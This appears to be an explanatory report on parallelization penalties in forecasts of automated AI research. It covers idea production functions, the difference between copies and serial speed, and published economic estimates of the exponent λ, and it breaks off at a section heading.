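# Parallelization penalties when scaling the number of AI researchers

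## What the parallelization penalty is and why forecasts need it

The parallelization penalty is the gap between growth in the number of researchers working at the same time and the smaller growth in the pace of progress. If a laboratory doubles its research staff and gets results only 40 per cent faster, the penalty is the missing 60 percentage points. It matters to AI forecasters because a company whose AI systems can do research could run thousands or millions of them at once, and a forecast then depends heavily on how much progress speeds up as more are added.

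Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers what happens when every input doubles. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by building a second factory just like the first. Research has no such guarantee, which is why it can incur a parallelization penalty. Two teams may find the same algorithm, and the second copy is nearly worthless because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the problem into different useful tasks, work on them in parallel, and combine the results.

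### The formula

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula that turns research inputs and the present level of technology into a rate of progress. In words, progress is faster with more research labour and with more equipment for testing ideas, and it slows as the technology advances, because people tend to find the easy improvements first. The technology here is AI software, meaning algorithms, data, training methods and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power. One simple version of the function for AI software is

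pace of progress = k × (s × N^λ)^α × C^(1−α) × A^(−β)

where the pace is the percentage growth rate of A, the level of AI software, and k is a constant that sets the units. The other symbols are:

- N, the number of copies at work at once. A copy is one running instance of an AI researcher. For a human laboratory, N is the headcount.
- s, the serial speed: how many times faster than a human researcher one copy thinks and works.
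- λ, the parallel exponent. Raising N to this power and multiplying by s gives effective labour.
- C, experiment compute: the computing power available for testing research ideas, as distinct from running the AI researchers.
- α, the labour share: the weight of research labour, as against experiment compute, in producing progress.
- β, the difficulty exponent: how fast further improvements become harder to find as the technology advances.

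Authors differ on where the exponents go, and the differences are not harmless, but this version is enough to fix the ideas.

When λ is 1, there is no penalty, and doubling the number of copies doubles the effective labour. When λ is 0.5, doubling the copies multiplies effective labour by only 1.41, so a lower λ means a heavier penalty. This is easy to get backwards because authors use "penalty" for both the effect and the exponent. A "parallelization penalty of 0.4" implies much larger losses than a "penalty of 0.7".

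The table gives the growth in effective labour for a few illustrative values of λ, with serial speed constant.

| Growth in number of copies | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 250 | 32 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 | 63,000 | 1,000 | 63 |

The value of λ matters much more for large expansions than for small ones. Using 0.8 instead of 0.5 for λ changes the estimate by 23 per cent when the number of researchers doubles, but by a factor of 63 when it grows a millionfold.

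The parallel exponent λ is also easy to confuse with the difficulty exponent β, since both describe diminishing returns. λ describes the effect of adding researchers at the same time, and β describes the effect of progress already made. For example, 100 researchers working for one year and 10 working for ten years both put in 100 researcher-years. If λ is 0.5 and we ignore β, the large group produces 10 units of effective labour and the small group about 32, because fewer people work at once. Records of real research seldom separate the two effects, because the number of researchers usually grows while the problems get harder. Trammell makes separating them the main requirement for any useful experiment on the penalty.

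The labour share causes a further loss, which is not strictly part of the parallelization penalty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power α = 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If experiment compute is fixed, a thousandfold rise in effective labour speeds up progress only about 45 times, even with no parallelization penalty. Anyone who sees only headcounts and results will see the two losses combined and may attribute both to λ.

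### Where the effort goes

Part of the loss is duplicated effort. Ten copies of one model, reading the same experiment logs, may all decide at once to test the same change to the training data, and so produce the same result ten times. Human researchers also duplicate work, but they at least differ in training and temperament. Trammell notes that the biases of today's AI models are highly correlated across instances, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

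Researchers also face coordination overhead, the effort spent dividing, communicating, checking and merging work instead of doing the research itself. Suppose one AI copy rewrites the code that prepares training data while another measures the effect of a new training method using the old code. Even if both do good work, someone has to repeat the measurement before the two changes can go into the same model. With a thousand such changes in a week, repeating measurements and reconciling changes becomes a large job.

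The third source is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in a project that must be done in order. For example, a team might train a small model, find a flaw, correct the data and train again. If the team needs four rounds of a week each, the project takes four weeks, whether the team has ten researchers or ten million. More chips allow more such chains to run in parallel, but only faster chips or a better method will shorten each one.

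Researchers have to choose which experiments to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Even with vast computing power, they could not avoid this wait by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

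Using a single exponent for all these losses is convenient but somewhat crude. Better assignment of tasks can reduce duplication, but adding researchers does not reduce serial depth at all. The formula looks least realistic for serial depth, because with any λ above zero, a large enough N makes progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of today's engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. In his model, the tools and methods of the day, which he calls parallelization technology, limit how much research effort anyone can use productively at once.

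### Why copying raises the stakes

Doubling the number of human researchers in a field takes years of recruiting and training, but a company can double its number of AI researchers by running more copies of a trained model on more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, shortly after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

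The number of copies, N, would also change over time. Forethought estimated from several lines of evidence that the computing power needed to run a language model at a given level of ability halves about every six months. At that rate, the same chips could run about four times as many copies after a year, before counting any help from the automated researchers. (A company might prefer to use the freed computing power for larger and more capable models, in which case N grows less.) Better software allows more copies, which in turn improve the software, and the strength of this loop depends partly on λ.

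So forecasters need λ for far larger expansions than anyone has measured it on. An exponent that economists fitted to human workforces growing by a few per cent a year could be too high or too low for a workforce that grows a thousandfold in months. Trammell thinks the change from human to machine research could bring a large one-time gain in how many researchers can usefully work together, because AI researchers can start with identical weights and context and can share code and logs without onboarding. He considers the sameness of current AI teams a severe limitation, but he expects developers to eventually make them more varied than human ones.

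Each copy may also run fast, and a speedup helps more than a proportional increase in the number of copies. A copy that works ten times faster than a person does ten days' work in a day without dividing the job or briefing anyone. It also finishes the thinking steps in a serial chain sooner, though it cannot shorten a training run. A forecast that multiplies the number of copies by their speed and treats the product as a headcount ignores this difference.

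The penalty applies to only one of the ways automation could speed up research, which is by increasing the number of copies, N. Individual copies may also become more intelligent or better at choosing which experiments to run. But in most models of self-improving AI, research speeds up mainly through a larger N, so an error in λ has a large effect on their forecasts.

### How far automation has come

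As of late 2026, AI agents do a good deal of AI research, and people still direct it. According to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once. However, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity.

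OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code that serves models. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

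Outside tests also show fast but uneven improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, counted in human working time. In METR's original tests the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and with much longer tasks added METR still finds exponential improvement in some capabilities. Models' judgment lags behind. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from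 METR's tests give task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data, so messy real work is evidently harder than the tests.

The closest thing to a measurement of the overall effect comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for growth in research compute. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

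These figures don't give a usable estimate of λ. Combining OpenAI's increase from one workday of effort to 4.1 with Anthropic's doubled pace gives a λ of about 0.49, because 4.1 to the power 0.49 is 2. But this calculation mixes two companies, treats an agent's day as equal to a researcher's, and ignores the growth in computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic so far. However, a doubling of pace is small compared with the expansions in the lower rows of the table, where the choice of λ matters most.

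### What a forecaster has to decide

To put the penalty into a forecast, someone has to decide, roughly in this order:

1. which formula to use, and whether λ applies to the number of copies alone or to speed and compute as well;
2. what starting value of λ to take from national and industry research data;
3. how far coordination costs in human teams, laboratories and software projects should move that value;
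4. how much of their work many similar researchers will duplicate;
5. how much weight to give to direct measurements on groups of AI agents, which are closer to the case in question but small in scale;
6. how much to credit faster thinking, separately from more copies;
7. what α to assume, and so how much speed-up remains when experiment compute is fixed;
8. whether λ stays constant while AI improves itself, or changes as the number of copies and the tools for coordinating them grow;
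9. how wide a range to put on the final figure.

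## Choosing the formula and what the exponent applies to

The formula in the previous section raises the number of copies, but not their speed, to the power λ. Many published models instead raise all research labour to λ, or labour and computing power together. With λ at 0.6, these choices can give answers that differ fourfold or more, so a value of λ is usable only with the formula it came from.

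### Where the power law comes from

The simplest version is

effective labour = N^λ

and it comes from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a model by Paul Romer in which twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, since their research workforces had grown for decades with no matching rise in growth. In the notation that he and John Williams later used, the repaired model is

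new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

where R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, δ is a constant, and φ describes how existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate, and the exponent on A becomes φ − 1, which is −β in the notation used here.

Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, suggested the name "stepping on toes effect" for the loss when λ is below 1, and many later papers use it. They wanted to know whether rich economies spend too much or too little on research. Duplication is a reason to suspect too much, because a firm that wins a patent race counts the whole prize as a gain even if a rival would have made the same invention a month later. The published version, with the same title (Jones and Williams, 1998), nevertheless concludes that the best level of research spending is at least two to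 four times the actual level. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) found exceptions to underinvestment only when duplication was extremely strong and interest rates were very high. Someone who wants to multiply the number of researchers by a million needs a more precise λ than that question required.

R in the 1999 paper is the amount of economic output that goes into research, not a headcount. That output pays for both scientists and laboratory equipment, so λ applies to total spending. The difference between spending and headcount can matter even for human researchers. Suppose a field's budget quadruples, salaries double because talent is scarce, and progress speeds up by 50%. The headcount has only doubled, so λ is 0.58 if it applies to people and 0.29 if it applies to money. AI copies do not bid up their own wages, so a forecaster who uses the lower figure for them would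 be including the effect of a salary increase that does not happen.

Human researchers think at roughly the same speed, so total labour is proportional to headcount and λ can apply to either. This stops being true once a company can choose between many slow AI copies and a few fast ones.

### Separating number from speed

The previous section's formula keeps the two apart:

effective labour = s × N^λ

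For example, a company could increase labour 900-fold with 900 copies at human speed, 30 copies at 30 times human speed, or one copy at 900 times human speed. The table gives effective labour in each case relative to one human researcher, assuming λ is 0.6 and ignoring experiment compute.

| Arrangement | λ on total labour, (s × N)^λ | λ on number only, s × N^λ |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 59 | 59 |
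| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 59 | 231 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 59 | 900 |

The left-hand column is wrong for the last row, because the formula cuts a single copy's output by more than 90%. A single copy has no colleagues, so it cannot duplicate their work or lose time coordinating with them.

If everything in a laboratory runs ten times faster, including the researchers, the meetings and the computers, the laboratory does in one day what it used to do in ten. Its pace therefore rises tenfold whatever λ is, however badly its members get in each other's way, and any such formula should give this result. The formula that applies λ to the number of copies does, but one that raises all research inputs to λ gives only about a fourfold speedup when λ is 0.6 (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

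An objection to Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff makes the same point with a more ordinary case. That model applied the penalty to the whole output of research. But suppose AI takes over all the coding, which had been half of the research cycle, so that the same researchers finish projects in half the time. (Automating coding alone cannot speed them up further, because the other half of the work remains. This is an instance of Amdahl's law.) Nobody has joined the team and no more work is being done in parallel, so the pace should double. Raising the whole speedup to the power λ gives only a 1.5-fold increase. In the example of 30 copies at 30 times human speed, the same mistake reduces the result from 231 to 59, losing about three-quarters of the gain.

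The objection seems correct, but extra speed is not always worth its full value. Giving s an exponent of 1 means assuming that a copy's whole job speeds up. If the copy spends most of the week waiting for a training run, some of its extra speed is wasted. This loss should be counted in the labour share α or as a lower s, not in λ, because it would be just as large with only one copy working.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper from Forethought, uses both forms. It models AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. One of its methods for estimating the first jump in the pace of software progress applies λ only to the number of copies. With λ at 0.6 and a labour share of 0.5, the extra copies multiply the pace by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it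 by 5.5, or about 15 in total. The paper's law of motion, the equation behind the rest of the simulation, instead combines labour and experiment compute into one research input and raises the whole input to λ. In that equation, a 900-fold rise in labour multiplies the pace by only 7.7.

The conflict is less serious than it looks because of how they measure software. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of copies, and they mean to convert gains in thinking speed and capability into that unit. With λ at 0.6, doubling the speed is worth 3.2 times as many copies, since 3.2^0.6 is 2. A 30-fold speed-up is worth about 290 times as many. Thirty fast copies then count as about 8,700 ordinary ones, and 8,700^0.6 is 231 again. So the law of motion treats speed correctly after this conversion, but entering copies times speed without it gives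 the wrong answer.

This conversion leaves open whether λ should also apply to compute. If experiment compute grows tenfold while labour stays the same, the pace rises 3.2-fold when λ applies only to copies and 2-fold when it applies to everything. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant, so the choice does not affect their results, but it would matter if someone added growing compute to their model. Two teams that unknowingly run the same experiment waste chips as well as labour, which is a reason to apply λ to both. But a laboratory that uses its new chips to make one experiment larger has not duplicated anything. Leaving compute outside the exponent is probably the better default for a single company that can see its own experiment queue.

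### One laboratory, a field or an economy

λ also depends on whose researchers it describes. In the models of Jones and Williams, each firm sees constant returns to its own research, while the economy as a whole has diminishing returns. This sounds contradictory, but both can be true at once because most of the duplication that a small firm causes falls on others.

For example, suppose a field has 100 firms with ten researchers each and a λ of 0.5. If one firm doubles its staff, the field's headcount rises by 1 per cent and its output by 0.5 per cent. The firm now has nearly 2 per cent of the researchers and makes nearly 2 per cent of the discoveries, so its output has almost doubled. About half of its gain consists of discoveries that its rivals would otherwise have made. An analyst who compared this firm with its rivals would find a λ of about 0.99, which would describe the firm accurately.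 If all 100 firms doubled their staff, though, each firm's output would rise by only 41 per cent.

A company that runs a million AI researchers employs most of the researchers in the field, so it cannot pass the duplication on to rivals in this way. The firm-level exponent therefore understates the company's parallelization penalty.

An exponent for the whole economy does not fit well either, and it is hard to tell whether it would be too high or too low. Some of the duplication Jones and Williams describe arises because firms work separately. They mention two researchers who unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing, and companies racing to be first with a more powerful chip. A single company with shared records can avoid much of this, which suggests a higher λ. But an economy can spread new researchers across fields such as medicine, materials and farming, while a company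 working on AI software has a narrower set of problems to divide among them, which suggests a lower λ.

The average ability of human researchers may also fall as a field grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that this decline accounts for around half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect, because the ablest people tend to enter research first. Copies of a model are equally able, so an exponent fitted to raw human headcounts includes a loss that does not apply to them.

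### Overnight increases and slow ones

Davidson and Houlden define their measure of diminishing returns, λ, as the number of times the pace of progress would double if the amount of parallel labour doubled instantaneously. Because the doubling is instantaneous, technology stays fixed, which keeps λ separate from the difficulty exponent β.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures show how large the confusion can be. They ask what it would take to make a century's worth of technological progress, at recent rates, in a decade. With λ at 0.75, the world would need an immediate increase in research effort to about 21.5 times its original level to raise the pace tenfold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace as ideas became harder to find, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years. Someone who compared only the original effort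 and pace with those at the end of the decade would see 620 times the effort and ten times the pace, and would calculate a λ of 0.36. More than half of the apparent penalty on this logarithmic scale would come from the rising difficulty of research, which β already covers, so using 0.36 with a separate β would count that difficulty twice.

"Returns to research", which Davidson and Houlden call r, needs the same care. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and it equals λα/β. It can easily be above 1, but an r of 1.2 does not mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace.

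Time to adjust has the opposite effect to rising difficulty. A laboratory that suddenly receives ten times as many researchers still has the same codebase, review process and list of projects. Given two years, it can split the codebase into parts that different groups can change separately, build tools for merging their results, and open new lines of research. So, setting aside rising difficulty, the exponent should be lower for an overnight increase than for one that an organisation has had time to absorb. Trammell gives Anthropic's development of agent teams as an example of investment in this kind of adjustment, because a project with a good system for coordinating agents can productively use more compute at once.

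An AI company that multiplies its copies within months is closer to the overnight case in calendar time. But if the copies can also rebuild their own tools in days, the company may be further from that case than a human laboratory would be. Nobody has good data on how these two effects balance. A forecaster could reasonably use a lower λ just after a large expansion and let it recover over time, which a single fixed value does not allow.

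### Average and marginal exponents

With a pure power law, λ is the same at every scale, so going from 10 to 20 researchers raises effective labour by the same proportion as going from 10 million to 20 million. This assumption is convenient, but there is little reason to believe it.

When λ can vary, the marginal and average exponents can differ. The marginal exponent is the percentage rise in effective labour for a 1 per cent rise in researchers, starting from the present number. The average exponent over a whole expansion is the logarithm of the growth factor in effective labour divided by the logarithm of the growth factor in researchers. Forecasting a thousandfold expansion requires the average exponent, but measurements on today's workforce give something close to the marginal one.

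(Neither is the same as the output of the marginal researcher. With a constant λ of 0.5, a group of 100 produces 10 units, or 0.1 each, and the next person to join adds only about 0.05. In a power law the last researcher always adds λ times the average.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse, crediting Trammell, give a reason to expect the marginal exponent to fall. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to split up, leaving additional researchers with tasks that are harder to do in parallel. Eventually a newcomer would have almost nothing useful to do, and progress would depend on experiments that must be run one after another.

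To represent this, they replace the power law with a logarithm. The pace of progress becomes θ × ln(S), where S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant, and they choose the units so that the marginal exponent today is 0.75. Multiplying the number of researchers by m then multiplies the pace by 1 + 0.75 × ln(m). The next table compares this with a constant λ of 0.75. Both versions leave out the rising difficulty of research.

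| Growth in number of researchers | Pace, constant λ = 0.75 | Pace, logarithmic formula | Average exponent, logarithmic | Marginal exponent at the end, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 times | 178 | 6.2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 10,000,000 times | 178,000 | 13 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The last row corresponds to the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, in their conservative scenario, in the decade after AI matches human research effort. Their main model, a power law that includes rising difficulty, converts this growth into more than three hundred years of progress. Under the logarithmic formula, without rising difficulty, the annual growth rate of technology reaches 19.6 per cent, about 13 times their figure of 1.5 per cent for the present rate. They concede that a century of progress in a decade then no longer clearly follows, especially if rising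 difficulty is included again.

The figure of 13 is illustrative, because the logarithm was matched only to the present value of 0.75 and not fitted to data. Everything beyond that value follows from the shape of the curve, and another curve with the same starting point could fall more slowly. The two formulas agree closely on a 5 per cent increase in staff but differ by a factor of more than 10,000 at the other end of the range.

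Past experience may not help much in choosing between the formulas. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to divide their work. If so, historical workforces were mostly too small to show where the exponent starts to fall. The logarithm still rises without limit, so it is a milder penalty than the ceiling in Trammell's model.

A constant exponent is easier to defend when N counts equivalents, the unit Davidson and Houlden use for software. Much of the growth in that count could come from making each copy more capable, which doesn't require dividing the problem into more pieces, so running out of separable tasks is less of a worry. It is a serious worry when N counts literal copies, and a forecaster should then either let λ fall as N grows or use an average exponent well below the one measured at today's scale. The simple power law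 is probably fine for a doubling or a fivefold increase in N.

### Checking someone else's λ

Before using a published λ in a forecast, check:

1. What the author raises to the power λ: copies, copies times speed, spending, or labour and compute together. If a tenfold speed-up of everything does not give a tenfold rise in pace, the formula penalises speed.
2. Whether the figure already includes the labour share. Davidson and Houlden's "diminishing returns to parallel labour" is λα, with a median of 0.3, and applying α a second time would halve the exponent.
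3. What the other symbols mean. S is software for Davidson and Houlden and researchers for MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also use α for a productivity constant.
4. Whose output the author measured. A small firm's results can show almost no penalty in a field where the penalty is heavy.
5. How long the expansion took, and whether the author separated λ from the rising difficulty of research.
6. How far the number of researchers grew in the evidence, compared with the growth in the forecast.
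7. Whether the figure is a marginal exponent at one scale or an average over the whole expansion. A marginal 0.75 today and an average of 0.16 over a ten-million-fold expansion can describe the same curve.

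## Estimating the exponent from national and industry research data

Economists have decades of data on research staff, research budgets, patents and productivity, which are the natural source for a starting value of λ. The data constrain the ratio of λ to β fairly well but barely constrain λ itself. The values in use range from about 0.2, an average over many statistical studies, to 0.75, which began as an assumption.

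### Why growth rates give only a ratio

With R for the number of researchers and everything else held constant, the idea production function reduces to

growth rate of technology = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

When technology grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side stays the same from year to year. The growth of R^λ must then exactly offset the growth of A^β, which means that

λ × growth rate of researchers = β × growth rate of technology

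Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent. Any pair of values in which β is four times λ fits these figures exactly. A λ of 1 with a β of 4 means there is no parallelization penalty but new ideas become harder to find very quickly, while a λ of 0.25 with a β of 1 means a heavy penalty and a mild rise in difficulty. Even a century of perfect measurements would not distinguish these pairs, because both predict 1 per cent growth every year.

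Because λ is hard to separate from β, forecasters usually choose λ first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors assumed a λ of 1 and estimated a β of 3.1 for the whole economy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this difficulty and use a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4. They took the 0.75 from Bloom's paper, where it is also an assumption. Both of their exponents are about a quarter lower than Bloom's main values, so the predicted growth rate barely changes.

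Models of AI software do the same. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ at 0.4 and divides it by an estimated ratio of 1.25 to get a difficulty exponent of 0.32. (The next calculation in its documentation uses a λ of 0.14, which would make the difficulty exponent 0.11.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates only the ratio, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

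Real growth is less smooth than in the example, so in principle its fluctuations could be used to estimate λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tested this on Bloom's data for the United States, which cover the 67 years from 1948 to 2014. Research staff and productivity rose together over that period, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes λ hard to estimate. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between the two series multiplies the useful number of observations by 1 − ρ², which here reduces 67 observations to about three.

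Erdil and colleagues' best fit has a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. The range within two standard errors of the λ estimate is about −0.3 to 3, which includes no penalty, an extremely heavy penalty, and extra researchers having no effect at all. They could not reject the hypothesis that extra researchers have no effect at the usual 5 per cent level, and they conclude that these data are only weak evidence that the research input affects productivity. They estimate the ratio of λ to β much more precisely. If λ is positive, the median estimate of the ratio is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056.

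The regression that produced the 1.33 estimate has only about three useful observations, so the estimate is not evidence that researchers speed each other up.

### What could separate the two exponents

A sudden change in the number of researchers would help, because λ determines the immediate effect on the pace of progress and β determines how fast that effect fades. The table continues the example above, but now the number of researchers doubles overnight and then keeps growing by 4 per cent a year.

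| Time | Growth of technology, λ = 1 and β = 4 | Growth of technology, λ = 0.25 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Immediately after | 2.00% | 1.19% |
| 10 years later | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| 50 years later | 1.07% | 1.11% |

In both cases, the doubling eventually leaves technology 19 per cent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The cases differ only in timing, and most of the useful information comes in the first decade or two.

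Real changes are rarely so sudden or so clean. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, which is abrupt for research funding. But a drug can take more than a decade to get from the laboratory to patients, so the jump in the first column would be spread over many years and could easily look like the gentler one in the second. National productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research. In the United States it fell between 1976 and 1983.

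Another approach is to compare countries or industries at a single point in time. If two industries have similar technology and one has twice as many researchers, the difference in their output of new ideas gives an estimate of λ. But companies hire researchers where they expect discoveries, so an industry with a promising new technology will have both more researchers and more ideas, and λ will look too high. Economists try to correct for this with an instrumental variable, an outside influence that affects discoveries only by changing research effort. A tax credit for research might qualify if the government did not design it with a particular technology in mind.

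Most studies of this kind use the number of new patents as the measure of output. They relate it to research input and the existing stock of ideas to estimate λ and φ separately. (φ is the exponent on existing ideas in the version by Jones and Williams, and equals 1 − β.) *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier results, including those of Michael Porter and Scott Stern for the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

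| Study | λ | φ | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues (1988) | 0.16–0.34 | not estimated | United States |
| Kortum (1993) | 0.12–0.30 | not estimated | United States |
| Porter and Stern (2000), simplest version | 0.39–0.48 | 0.84–1.19 | OECD |
| Porter and Stern (2000), allowing for ideas from abroad and changes over time | 0.30–0.85 | 0.02–0.90 | OECD |
| Porter and Stern (2000), allowing for links of region, language and trade | 0.20–0.36 | 0.85–0.94 | OECD |
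| Gong and colleagues (2004) | 0.10–0.48 | 0.10–0.83 | United States and Germany |
| Abdih and Joutz (2006) | 0.21 | 1.44 | International |

Porter and Stern's estimates alone range from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on how they account for ideas from abroad. A thousandfold increase in researchers would multiply effective labour by about 4 at the low end of that range and about 350 at the high end.

Abdih and Joutz's estimates of λ and φ are hard to believe together. With φ at 1.44, a constant number of researchers would produce ever faster growth, which is even further from the historical record than the model Jones set out to fix. This casts doubt on their λ as well, because research staff and the stock of ideas tend to rise together, so a regression that overestimates the effect of the stock will underestimate the effect of the staff. Patent studies could plausibly have this problem, since a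 country whose companies patent habitually will have many old patents and many new ones, whether or not the old ideas help anyone find new ones. If so, many of the low values of λ in the table are too low.

### The pooled average of 0.2

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, treating each estimate as one observation to identify features of the studies that explain why the estimates differ. It includes only studies that account for existing knowledge as well as research input. The 2018 working-paper version cites work on OECD members, East Asian economies, and Spanish and other European regions.

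The average λ is around 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 15 per cent, and a millionfold increase makes it 16 times as fast. With a λ of 0.75, a millionfold increase would make progress about 32,000 times as fast.

Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, which usually inflates an average because authors and journals are less likely to publish estimates that are close to zero or have the wrong sign. If that happened here, correcting for it would push λ below 0.2. But their other findings suggest that measurement flaws lower the average, and this effect may well be larger.

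The estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research input by labour instead of other resources, as one would expect if part of every increase in spending goes into higher pay.

Estimates of λ are also higher when a study uses instrumental variables, which suggests that research effort is measured with error. If the main problem were that companies hired more researchers wherever discoveries were likely, instruments should lower the estimates. Suppose half of the variation in measured effort between countries is noise, for example because their statistical offices define a researcher differently. A simple regression would then give only about half of the true λ, because the noise has no effect on discoveries. A good instrument is unrelated to the noise and so removes this bias.

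The same explanation fits the lower estimates from studies that measure research input by population, which is a very rough guide to the number of researchers. It may also fit the lower estimates from samples of rich countries only, because these countries differ less from one another in research effort, so errors of a given size make up more of the measured variation. Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can change the number of patents with no change in research, and that using such a count to measure research input would lead to a very low λ.

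Comparisons between countries also have a bias in the opposite direction, because they leave out losses that fall on others. A country that expands its research will duplicate some work done abroad, and may win patents that foreign companies would otherwise have won. The same problem arose with the single firm in the previous section.

So 0.2 is better read as a typical published coefficient than as a measurement of how much researchers get in each other's way. It still makes a λ close to 1 harder to defend, since most of the studies would have to be wrong by a large factor in the same direction.

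### Higher pay for the same researchers

Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds slowly to demand because training one takes years. Using US survey data on the wages of scientific personnel, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that government research spending raised wages significantly, especially in occupations tied to defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such rise, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on the study. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

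Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research a policy buys may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

Even a salary rise in line with Goolsbee's figures, smaller than the extreme case of doubling in the previous section, lowers the measured λ considerably. Suppose the true λ is 0.5 and a government increases its research budget by 10 per cent. If researchers' pay rises by 3 per cent, the budget pays for only 6.8 per cent more researchers. The pace of progress then rises by 3.3 per cent, because 1.068^0.5 is 1.033. An economist who measures the budget and the pace of progress, but not pay, will solve 1.10^λ = 1.033 and get a λ of 0.34.

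Spending growth is the sum of price growth and quantity growth, a split that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also uses. The apparent λ is roughly the true λ multiplied by the share of spending growth that pays for more research. Goolsbee's range implies a share between 67 and 77 per cent. If all the studies behind the pooled average had used spending, correcting them would raise the average from 0.2 to between 0.26 and 0.30, still far below 0.75.

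The correction is smaller in practice because some studies count people and others divide spending by a wage. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al.) uses the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Dividing by this wage removes the general rise in graduate pay, but not an extra rise for physicists when the government decides to build more missiles.

### Falling average ability

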